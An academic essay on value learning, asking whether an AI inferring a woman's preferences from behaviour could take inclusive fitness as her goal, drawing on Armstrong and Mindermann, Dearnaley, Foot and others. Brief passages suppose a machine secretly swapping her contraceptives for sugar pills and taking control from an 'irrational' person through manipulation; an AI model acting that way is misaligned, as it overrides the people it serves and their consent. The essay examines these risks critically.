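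### A predictor with no people in it

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on value learning, doubts that the search for better predictions would lead a capable machine to the intentional stance. In *The AI is the model*, he calls the model with which an AI best predicts the world its "native ontology". When Steiner wants to go to the gym, we would like the machine to represent a collection of atoms as a man who wants to go to the gym. But a machine trained only to predict will keep whatever model predicts best, and that model need not divide the world into people. Its units might be smaller than a person, like Dennett's particles, or much larger.

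Rewarding the machine for using little computing power might not help either. Steiner points out that the psychological models people use have changed over history, so efficiency alone does not single out one way of understanding humans. A machine might find a short and accurate description of us that we would not recognise.

His essay *Humans aren't agents* adds that even the intentional stance gives different answers depending on how closely we look. A thermostat seems to want the whole house to be warm. If we block the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing to clear them, and now seems to want only the ground floor to be warm. We can correct our account for each new situation, but we end up describing voltages instead of wants. Steiner thinks people are similar. In the ancestral environment he would have behaved as though he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. In a modern one he eats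 Doritos, so we say he wants things that taste good. If somebody pumped heroin into his brain, he would seek more of it, and we would have to turn to anatomy and chemistry to explain why. He denies that any one of these levels of description contains his true values.

The comparison with the thermostat is weaker than Steiner suggests. If a woman's bedroom is cold, she will look for the blocked vent, and if she can't open it she may buy a heater. One desire explains what she does in many situations where a thermostat would fail, so we have to revise our account of her much less often. But Steiner is right that we sometimes have to revise it, and the heroin example shows that the difficulty remains however flexible the agent is.

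One reader of the essay replied that a model of people as complicated thermostats would never predict that people would write books about thermostats. The reader argued that a model good enough to predict its own invention has to treat at least some people as agents. Steiner answered that a sufficiently detailed physical model could predict the books without treating anyone as an agent. He also thought that a psychological model might split the function of wanting among several parts, none of which corresponded to a want. His answer seems right, since Dennett's Martians could presumably predict the contents of a library.

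Another reply was that the intentional stance takes less work. We can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen chess opponent, although we can't predict his moves. To get the same result from a model of how his mind works, we would have to be able to play as well as he does. This explains why the intentional stance is so valuable to anyone less capable than the person they are predicting, but the machine that worries Steiner is more capable than the people it is predicting. We could also predict Kasparov's victory from a table of past results, without considering what he wants.

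A third reader objected that people, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires, so a good model of what they want has to include this ability. Steiner mostly agreed, but thought that introspection is better at producing words than at ranking every possible state of the world. A value learner can still make good use of those words. For example, a woman who says she doesn't want a child this year can answer the question that matters to her doctor without ranking every possible world.

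Dennett also replies that the Martians in his story must at least see themselves as having beliefs and desires, since they observe, theorise and communicate. They must treat others the same way if they want to find out what others know. A machine that asks a woman what she wants, and takes her answer as information, is treating her as someone with beliefs and desires. So a learner that relies on conversation will need the intentional stance even if it could predict her movements without it.

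Existing language models offer some reassurance, because they learn largely by predicting text that people have written, and people constantly write about what other people want. This is presumably why Ying and colleagues could get a language model to write programs that represented agents with goals. But such a model may have learned to talk about desires because its training text describes them, and a later system that learned mainly from sensors might not learn to do so.

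Steiner suggests that the machine should learn from people how they understand one another. It would then describe a woman's wants roughly as she and her friends would, even if it had a more accurate way to predict what she would do.

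## Can behaviour and simplicity rule out fitness as a person's goal?

A value learner that describes the woman on the pill as her friends would, as a person with aims, still has to work out what those aims are. In the earlier comparison, five choices of contraception favoured her own plans over inclusive fitness by 22,000 to 1. But that result assumed Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose what serves their goals best. A learner that also considers stranger ways of turning goals into actions can always find one that fits her choices even if her goal is to spread her genes.

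### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is possible for any goal and any behaviour. They made the learner's task as easy as they could by assuming that it already knows the person's policy, which is a complete account of what she would do in every situation. The learner then has to split the policy into two parts. One is a reward function *R*, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. The other is a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and reward pair is compatible with a policy π if

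*p*(*R*) = π

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The man who loses to his daughter at chess may want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. He may also want a cup of tea and have a planner that makes him lose at chess whatever he wants.

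Watching him for longer won't help, because the learner in the theorem already knows everything he would ever do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar point about records of a person's life. If two worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

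### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

The planner that makes a tea-lover lose at chess looks contrived. People normally avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann made the principle exact by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then described three pairs that fit anybody:

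- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest score at each moment.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest score.

They call these pairs degenerate. The razor doesn't remove them because they are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits her. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for that simplest pair into a program for her policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. A few more lines turn the program for her policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs.

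Every sensible pair of planner and reward function has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If we reverse all the scores in the reward function and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, the behaviour stays the same. A woman who wants a degree and studies sensibly acts exactly like one who dreads a degree and reliably does what serves her goals worst. The second description is longer than the first by little more than two minus signs.

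Other measures of simplicity don't help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy itself. Nor does requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, because we could then say that she wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do exactly what she does.

The argument has a gap, though, because a degenerate pair that is nearly as simple as the sensible one may still be much less probable. The usual way to turn complexity into a prior is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair were the simplest, and a degenerate pair took only 20 more bits, the sensible pair would be about a million times as probable under the prior. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and switching languages can change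 a comparison by more than 20 bits. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to specify its strength in each case. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because in each of them she is either never or always mistaken. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

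This is weaker than their proofs. A description can contain a lot of detail and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The laws of physics imply facts about experiments that nobody has run, yet they are much shorter than a list of everything that has happened. If human behaviour comes from goals and biases, a description of them might be similarly short. But someone who only wants predictions needn't be precise about where the laws end and the starting conditions begin, as long as the two together predict well. A value learner has to be careful about separating the planner from the reward, because it will serve the reward and try to make up for the planner's mistakes.

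Simplicity might even count against attributing any goals to people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people learn from those around them what is appropriate, and then act by completing familiar patterns. On this view, preferences result from that process rather than drive it. The proposal is supposed to be simpler than theories of rational choice because it needs no mechanism for maximising utility and no utility function for every context. This advantage depends on the ambitious claim that the proposal can reproduce everything those theories explain. If it can, Occam's razor will lead a learner towards something like the degenerate pair on which the woman wants nothing.

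### A planner from the ancestral environment

Degenerate pairs are easy to dismiss as tricks, but fitness can also go with a planner that has some biology behind it. The following example is an invented illustration, not a finding. Suppose that the woman wants to maximise her inclusive fitness, and that her planner does what would have served this goal in the environment of her ancestors. She knows what her actions lead to today, but her planner scores the results by what they would have done for an ancestor:

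*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *F*(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*

Here *P* is the chance that action *a* leads to outcome *o* today, and *F* is how much that outcome would have added to an ancestor's fitness. Sex scores high because it used to lead to children, and good social standing scores high because it used to help people raise their children. Suppose avoiding a birth at a bad time also scores high, because ancestors could delay births only briefly and those who did kept more of their other children alive.

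Contraception lets her have sex, keep her standing and avoid a badly timed birth. Suppose that all this makes it worth 2 units more than the alternative. With *β* at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(contraception | fitness, ancestral planner) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.88

This is the same probability that her own plans gave, so each choice of contraception no longer favours either hypothesis. The odds after five choices are 1 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. If a learner started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of fitness, the odds would be the same after five million choices.

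Cleverer tests have the same problem. The woman would ring the pharmacy if her pills were faulty, but someone with this planner would too, since she would know what the pills do. The planner also fits the woman's love for her adopted son, because among her ancestors a small child raised in the household was usually a relative. She would feed him no better if a DNA test showed that he was her nephew, but the planner can ignore the result because her ancestors had no DNA tests.

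The example is designed to produce a tie, and contraception might not score so well under real ancestral conditions. But the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that whenever her behaviour would break the tie, some adjustment to the planner will restore it.

### Does the ancestral environment cost too much to describe?

A defender of simplicity could reply that modelling a person as an ancestral planner requires a description of a vanished world, with its foods, dangers, diseases and customs, while modelling her as an ordinary planner requires only a list of what she wants. But that list may also be long, and much of it might follow from the description of the ancestral world.

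Suppose that listing her aims takes 10,000 bits, while describing the ancestral world takes 9,000 and another 1,500 cover what it doesn't explain, such as why she is studying chemistry and not law. The fitness pair is then 500 bits longer, and the prior disfavours it by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. If the ancestral world took 8,000 bits, the fitness pair would be 500 bits shorter, and the prior would favour it by the same factor. These odds depend on counts that nobody knows how to make, and on what information the learner already has. A machine already trained on human evolution for other purposes would need very few extra bits to describe the ancestral world.

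Neither pair can be much simpler than the other, because each can use the other's shortcut. If describing the ancestral world is the shortest way to specify her aims, the learner can generate the list of aims from that description and give it to an ordinary planner. If the list itself is shorter, the learner can build a planner that pursues everything on the list whatever its goal is, and set fitness as the goal. Either way, the two pairs differ by only a few lines of code, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. Even if the extra lines needed to define fitness counted against it, a learner that chose by simplicity would have just as much reason to drop the list of aims as her goal and infer that she wants nothing.

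Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider a related proposal to treat people's biases as rational in an "ancestral" range of environments. They object that it would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". They are surely right about human goals, but if their own argument is sound, they can't have learned this from behaviour and simplicity alone.

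### The same acts, opposite help

The tie matters because the two pairs imply different answers about which of the woman's actions are mistakes. It wouldn't matter if the learner only had to predict what she will do. If she is following her own plans, a helpful machine will remind her to take her pill and find her another pharmacy when the usual one runs out. If she wants to spread her genes and has an out-of-date planner, every pill she takes is a mistake, and the machine could serve her goal by swapping the pills for sugar pills.

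A learner that thought the two hypotheses equally likely could not even choose between these. On the scale used earlier, supplying the pill gains 2 units if she is following her own plans and loses 2 if she wants fitness. The expected gain is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

which is no better than doing nothing. (This assumes that a unit of one goal is worth as much as a unit of the other, which is a further assumption that her behaviour can't support.)

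The danger grows with how irrational the machine infers she is. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine maximizing an irrational person's reward function could often achieve more reward by taking control away from her, through manipulation or worse. The ancestral planner makes her look very irrational, because it implies she has worked against her own goal for years.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

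The learner needs a normative assumption to exclude fitness. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* defines such an assumption as one that distinguishes between pairs that lead to the same policy. One can build these assumptions into the prior, or apply them as an extra update whenever the learner observes something relevant. Armstrong regards them as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way of discovering it, because no observation could confirm them.

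The obvious assumption to add is that people's reports of what they want are usually right. The woman says she doesn't want a child at present, and would probably laugh at the suggestion that she wants to spread her genes. If we assume such reports are usually right, hers rule out fitness as her goal. Otherwise her words are just more behaviour, which the ancestral planner model can explain if agreeable talk helped her ancestors. But people lie and deceive themselves, and a later essay, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, explains that a machine can't simply learn to filter out the lies, because it would need examples that people had labelled as lies, and those labels would be more human answers that could also be false.

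Regret is a narrower kind of report. In Armstrong's example, someone is given a sword or an iPhone at random, and says he is happy if he gets the sword but unhappy if he gets the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, he prefers the sword. He could still be thoroughly irrational, because he might have tried to lie about his preference and failed. The woman would probably regret a missed pill that led to a pregnancy. She might one day regret having had no children, but she is unlikely to regret never having donated eggs, although donation could have spread her genes without a pregnancy. These regrets count against fitness as her goal, but leave open whether she wants children. Expressions of regret are less reliable when people are being polite about a present, and one reader of the essay pointed out that they tell us nothing about the preferences of someone who regrets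 every choice.

Another possible assumption is that people's deliberate choices show their aims better than their hasty ones. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows why the learner can't get this from the choices themselves. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

*η* + *β* × Δ

where Δ is how much better the option would seem after full deliberation, *β* is how much attention the person pays, and *η* is a default tendency. A probability of 0.88 means log-odds of 2. The woman may value contraception by 2 units, with *β* at 1 and no default. But she would choose in the same way if, on full deliberation, she valued it at −2 and had a default of 4 in its favour. A strong enough habit could therefore rescue fitness without any help from her ancestors.

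Xing found that the time people took to make a choice gave information about the size of the difference that the choice alone did not. If the woman spent weeks reading about contraception before deciding, a large unthinking default is a poor explanation for her choice. The learner must still assume that what she concludes after careful thought is what she wants. Fitness would then remain a possible goal only if careful thought led people to pursue it, and students of evolutionary biology don't usually stop taking contraceptive pills.

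The learner could also rely on judgements of error that most people share. Nearly everyone thinks that anchoring is a bias, and Armstrong has yet to hear anyone argue that people really value goods at prices close to random numbers. He would bet that people also pay more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. He places this somewhere between a bias and rational behaviour, but would call it perfectly rational if the sale were broadcast to the world. We judge the cases differently because we think insults and reputation matter to people and random numbers do not. Similarly, the woman's friends would call a forgotten pill a slip, but not the pills she remembers to take. Communities that disapprove of contraception think she is doing wrong, not that she is failing to get what she wants.

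Shared judgements help less in disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Still, all four assumptions rule out fitness as a goal, even though they may lead to different conclusions about the third slice of cake. To consider fitness a possible goal again, the learner would have to assume something quite different, such as that a person's goals are whatever selection favoured her traits for, and her behaviour couldn't refute that assumption either.

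### Can we look inside instead?

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how the woman's mind works might get round it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Four tens are unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice's decision to stay in fits two explanations. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

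If we count only planners that correspond to something a brain does, the ancestral planner is hard to take seriously, because there is no sign that anybody's brain calculates ancestral fitness. Selection gave people particular tastes that made the calculation unnecessary. This is a good reply, but it needs its own premise, that a goal must play some part in producing the behaviour. We would also have to know, as Armstrong and Mindermann warn, that the parts of Alice's procedure mean what we take them to mean, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with their meanings.

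### What economists and later researchers assume

Economists have faced much the same problem for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choices alone can't reveal both what people want and what they believe. Researchers can infer one if they know the other. For example, they could work out how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chances, because they can safely assume the players want to win.

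To infer preferences, economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption would exclude the ancestral planner, which treats sex as though it still led to children at the old rate. It is much too strong as a general claim about people, but the learner needs only the small part of it that says the woman acts on what she knows about the pill. If she wanted to spread her genes and acted on that knowledge, she would stop taking it.

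*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, even with the planner fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the person's situation. Roughly, we could give the woman extra points for entering her second year at university and take them back when she leaves it, adjusting for the delay, without changing what she does. Rawat and Rust add that rewards which fit equally well in one environment can lead to different predictions in another. Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can remove most of this ambiguity, if we know their beliefs. This problem is milder than the one about planners, because shifting points between the woman's years at university will not turn a wish for a degree into a wish for descendants.

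In practice, the planner will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people can depart from the standard models before a learner draws false conclusions. They doubt that anyone will ever eliminate such mismatches, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise their earlier result that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be sure of finding the best actions only if people take the best actions most often. So if the woman really did want fitness and had the ancestral planner, the original calculation would have missed it, and each pill she took would have raised the probability it assigned to the wrong answer.

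Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and propose a practical way round it. They train a machine on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it learns to infer rewards without anyone specifying a planner. In simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. It requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as the training examples, and somebody has to supply the correct rewards for those examples. For a robot arm reaching for a target, the researchers know the reward because they set the task. For the woman, somebody would have to decide which reward to assign to each example, and if they always chose fitness, the machine would learn to infer fitness.

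## Should a value learner serve evolved functions or a person's own aims?

Whoever assigns those rewards needs moral or practical reasons to decide what the machine should serve, because more evidence about the woman's behaviour will not settle the question. Hardly anyone would choose to have a machine maximise people's inclusive fitness. A more attractive way to base a value learner on natural selection is to have it serve the preferences that selection gave people, rather than the spread of genes that explains those preferences.

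### Human values as evolved preferences

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out a proposal of this kind in his LessWrong essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025). He wanted to improve on coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a machine would predict what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals, and then act on the wishes that humanity came to share. Dearnaley finds this too vague to stake human survival on. Nobody knows whether the wishes of wiser and wiser people would ever settle, or settle on only one answer.

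He suggests telling the machine that human values are evolved adaptations, the preferences about outcomes that humans have as social animals. His examples include liking flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, honesty, and freedom within limits. Some of these preferences concern a person's own interests, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to other people.

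Dearnaley's machine would serve what people like, not their evolutionary fitness. People may like flowers because flowers led their ancestors to food, but the machine would plant flowers in a city simply because people like them. His definition also lets scientists start work without first settling what is truly right. He admits that they have a long way to go, since much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories, and the evidence on grief was typical. He defines what the machine should look for but leaves finding it to future research.

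Dearnaley also accepts that evolved preferences rank only some outcomes. Nearly everyone thinks it would be terrible if AI killed all humans, but people's shared preferences don't settle how a society should balance individual rights against cohesion. An individual's evolved preferences are incomplete too. The woman on the pill presumably has evolved preferences for sex, for the company of children and for the respect of her friends. His definition doesn't determine which of these should take priority when she decides whether to have a child this year, so the machine would still have to find out what she wants.

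### The taste for sugar

Dearnaley claims that his proposal has the advantage of coming with a theory of error, because evolutionary mismatch would show the machine where to look for mistakes. He imagines it noticing that people love sugar and fat and then get diabetes and heart attacks. It could let them eat what they like, serve the tastes they would have if selection had fully adapted them to modern life, or look for a compromise. It could also develop better versions of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, so that their evolved tastes did less harm.

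Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology does not settle whether a value learner should serve evolved functions or a person's own aims. He looks instead at how societies leave people alone when little is at stake, and turn to nagging, warning labels and shame as the danger grows. Most people want some of this, because they like sugar but also want to stay alive. He thinks the value learner should discuss with us what we would want if we were wiser and better informed. This is Yudkowsky's formula, to which Dearnaley adds "and also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

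One reader commented that the proposal therefore seemed to continue Yudkowsky's idea rather than replace it. Dearnaley largely agreed. He still thinks that evolution gives research a firmer starting point, and adds that the willingness to reconsider our values is itself an evolved adaptation. That may be true, but it gives the machine no more guidance, because the machine would have to follow people's reflection wherever it led, whether or not their ability to reflect had evolved.

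Sugar is also an easy case for the theory of error. A heart attack at seventy barely reduces the number of descendants a man leaves, yet he badly wants to avoid it. Contraception reduces a woman's descendants far more, and she does not regard it as a mistake. If we measured errors by lost fitness, taking the pill would be a much worse error than eating too much sugar. Serving the tastes people would have if fully adapted to modern life could be worse still for her. Where contraception is cheap and reliable, selection will presumably favour people who actively want many children, so a machine that served those tastes would treat her as if she wanted a large family. Dearnaley avoids this result only by letting people say which of their evolved preferences they regard as a problem.

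### Whose tribe?

Other readers objected to the preferences themselves. One pointed out that they include ambition and the love of dominance, so we can't equate human values with what is good or even safe. Dearnaley agreed that an AI with human drives would be dangerous. He thinks of AI as a tool, like a beaver's dam, that people should build to look after them rather than itself. This view deals with the AI's ambitions, but not with those of the people it serves.

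The same reader thought that anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology will probably arrive at tribalism, because concern for all of humanity is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley accepted that our ancestors cared mainly about their own tribe. But in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, he thought that intelligent people should treat the whole species and its pets as their tribe. The reader replied that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment.

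The reply shows that many people have not taken Dearnaley's advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. The advice is a problem for his proposal because it does not come from natural selection, which did not favour equal concern for eight billion strangers. He recommends such concern because people who think about modern war can see that tribalism threatens what they care about. As with sugar, their considered aims determine which adaptations the machine should serve.

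When the reader complained that human values conflict, Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only what the great majority share, which could include conditional tendencies, such as caring more about social cohesion after growing up in a dangerous time. The reader later added that people with largely the same genes have different blood types and may have different moral types too, and that political questions often divide people about equally. If so, shared values would not settle many of those questions for a machine that sets policy for everyone. The definition is even less useful for a machine that helps a particular woman, because most people don't share her wish to study chemistry.

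### What is good for a human being?

Some philosophers think we can learn what is good for us from facts about our species, without appealing to fitness. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and its best-known modern versions are by Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson.

Thompson drew attention to the kind of sentence found in nature guides, such as "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying." The sentence is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed, because it describes the mayfly's form of life, or how mayflies live, rather than what happens to the average mayfly. Foot argued that such descriptions give us a standard for individuals. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt. Humans depend on being able to trust one another's word, so there is something wrong with a person who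 breaks promises whenever it suits her. An individual that meets its species' standards is in a position to flourish, although bad luck can still prevent it.

Foot distinguished her standard, which depends on the part a trait plays in the life of the species, from selected function, which depends on the trait's history of selection. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be, because other goods in human life, such as demanding work, can give someone a reason to renounce a family. So she would see nothing wrong with the woman on the pill, whereas a reverse engineer would see a mechanism that no longer has its proper effect.

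A machine would find it hard to apply Foot's standard. Humans have raided their neighbours throughout history, and a nature guide to our species might include this. Foot could answer that humans don't need raids to flourish, but that answer depends on a view about which human lives go well, and an observer can't get that view just by recording how humans live. In 1995 John McDowell raised a different problem by imagining a wolf that acquires the ability to reason and asks why it should hunt when it could let the others do the work. The wolf knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask what that has to do with its own decision. People are always in this position. Foot thought that a person who cannot see the force of such needs is reasoning badly, but the wolf's question seems sensible.

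*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives the species much less authority over what counts as flourishing. It calls for AI systems that actively support flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It starts with Aristotle but also considers Confucian and Buddhist accounts, and concludes that no single account should govern everyone. It argues that users should decide what flourishing means for them, and may authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their "higher-order goals". Such a system would serve a person's own aims, though not her passing whims.

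### Who would the machine be helping?

In Dennett's story of the hibernation robot, the robot's owner will thaw if it abandons its mission, so the owner is harmed. Nobody is in the owner's position when a person ignores her evolved functions. Natural selection has no welfare or point of view, and a gene is no better off for having more copies. So a machine that helps the woman avoid pregnancy does not harm natural selection or her genes. If the children she could have had would have enjoyed their lives, that would be a reason to care about the children rather than about her evolved functions, and it would apply equally to children who were not related to her.

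This is a good argument against serving fitness, but it doesn't count against Dearnaley's view, since people can be miserable when their evolved preferences go unmet. It also depends on the premise that the machine's job is to benefit someone.

Unlike selection, people can also consent, object and correct the machine. Their answers are valuable as information. Earlier, a learner that was evenly divided between the woman's own plans and fitness expected to gain nothing by supplying the pill, because it would gain 2 units on one hypothesis and lose 2 on the other. Suppose it offers her the pill instead, and she will accept only if the pill serves her goal. The expected gain is then

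0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

so it does better to ask. But the calculation assumes that her answer reflects her goal. If she wanted fitness and had an out-of-date planner, she would take the pill anyway, and asking would gain nothing. As evidence, then, consent depends on the normative assumption that people are usually right about what they want.

Consent also matters apart from what it reveals about a person's values. A surgeon who is correctly certain that an operation would help a patient still needs his permission to perform it. A machine that arranges someone's life seems to need that person's permission for the same reason, and natural selection cannot give it. The person can also correct the machine by complaining the same day, whereas a mistake about fitness would show up only in births and deaths, perhaps generations later.

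Some people can't consent. A paramedic who finds an unconscious stranger knows nothing about his aims, so she works from what hearts and lungs are for and what humans generally need. The design stance and Foot's natural goodness both help her guess what the man would want or what would be good for him, but the guess can be wrong. If she finds a valid document in his pocket refusing resuscitation, she should stop, even though his heart has the same function as before. A newborn has no such wishes yet, so for her we have to rely on general human needs for much longer.

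The machine's role gives another reason to serve a person's own aims. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to the jobs they do, and that a general-purpose assistant should be a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants. When she faces a hard choice, say between two careers, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating her. It serves her aims but doesn't simply do whatever she says, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

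Under the argument from role, fitness can still be the right target for some machines. A machine that runs a captive-breeding programme for condors should track how many young they raise and how their genes spread. An assistant helping a woman with her diary would fail at its job if it pursued the same goals for her. But whoever builds a machine chooses its job, and a government worried about falling birth rates might provide free assistants whose real task was to produce more babies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on the standards, and that requirement would probably rule out such assistants. Their argument therefore relies on consent as well as on the assistant's role.

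### From origins to values

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to slip from statements about what is the case to ones about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Someone would make this mistake by arguing that people ought to spread their genes because selection favoured traits that did so.

Dearnaley tries to avoid Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is". When he writes that people "should" do something, he usually means that humans tend to judge that they should. Elsewhere he means that it would increase their fitness, or that an engineer would do it because the customers would be happier. This works as long as he is only defining what "human values" refers to, but someone still has to decide to build a machine that serves those values. Only the engineer's sense of "should" gives much reason to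 build it, and that reason depends on what the customers want.

Hume's remark applies equally to serving a person's own aims. The fact that the woman does not want a child does not by itself imply that a machine ought to help her avoid one. Both positions need a normative premise. Most people already accept the premise that one should help others on their own terms, within limits, as doctors, lawyers and friends do, but very few accept that anyone should promote the spread of other people's genes.

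Facts about a value's origins might undermine it, even if they can't establish it. Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments of this sort in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. In their illustration, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody once gave him a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but he has lost his reason for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, selection plays the role of the pill. According to these arguments, selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was good or right, so we have no reason to trust those values.

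Sharon Street gave a well-known version of this argument in 2006, aimed at realists, who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. If selection had nothing to do with such truths, it could have led us to them only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, but Street argues that this is bad science. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and we don't need to add that they had noticed a truth about value. Street thinks that antirealists, for whom value depends on our attitudes, escape this dilemma.

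The argument does not support treating fitness as the real value. The man who learns about the pill has no reason to adopt the aims of whoever made it. Likewise, if selection is a poor guide to value, it would be odd to conclude that what selection favours is the real value.

The debunking argument is a bigger problem for Dearnaley's proposal. His machine would be designed to find the preferences that selection gave us, including the favouritism towards relatives and allies that debunkers find most suspicious. He can reply that he never called these preferences correct. But then their evolutionary origin can't be a reason to serve them, and the only reason left is again that people have them and want them satisfied.

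A person's own aims are also partly open to debunking, because selection influenced them too. If the woman believes that distant strangers matter less than her neighbours, she may need a better defence of that belief than that it seems obvious. But her wish not to have a child this year involves no claim about what everyone should value, so there is nothing in it to debunk. A machine that serves her aims can also leave her to judge such arguments herself. Dale and Saad point out that if people would want to revise their values in light of how those values evolved, a machine that served their preferences would have to take this into account. The principle that we should respect people's aims is more open to debunking than the aims themselves, since it is presented as correct and one could probably give an evolutionary explanation of it too.

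Dale and Saad are also concerned that an AI may come across these arguments and change its own values, even if inverse reinforcement learning has taught it a person's aims perfectly. But an AI trained to accept good debunking arguments might learn to discount our prejudice against animals because it grew out of tribal instincts, and then discount the importance of friends and family, which grew out of similar instincts. They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, as long as people can still correct them. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with very different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the rest.

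Caution makes sense here, because wrongly accepting a debunking argument could make a safe machine dangerous, and accepting one would not fix a machine that was already dangerous. But this reasoning assumes that the machine's initial values are at least tolerable. Dale and Saad themselves warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

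### Desires that people would rather not have

Serving a person's own aims would be a bad policy if it meant buying cocaine for a woman who is trying to quit. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to exclude desires like hers for the drug. People want things such as cocaine, but they also have wants about which of their desires they act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and wants to refrain, but he also wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt thinks that when the addict takes the drug, the force that moves him is not really his own. A learner that adopted this view would serve the desires that a person endorses on reflection.

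Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only one more desire. If the urge to smoke does not represent the addict's own aims, it is unclear why his wish to be rid of the urge should, and adding a third desire in favour of the second only postpones the problem. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself so decisively that no further question arises. This is true of some people, but an addict who is torn between the two desires may never make such a commitment.

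The best reason for a learner to give weight to the woman's resolution may be how much of her life it organises. She throws away the pipe, asks a friend to look after her money and takes a longer way home to avoid her dealer. She does these things when she is thinking clearly, to control what she will do later. She doesn't arrange her calm mornings to protect her cravings. A learner can observe this difference, but it has to assume that the difference matters morally.

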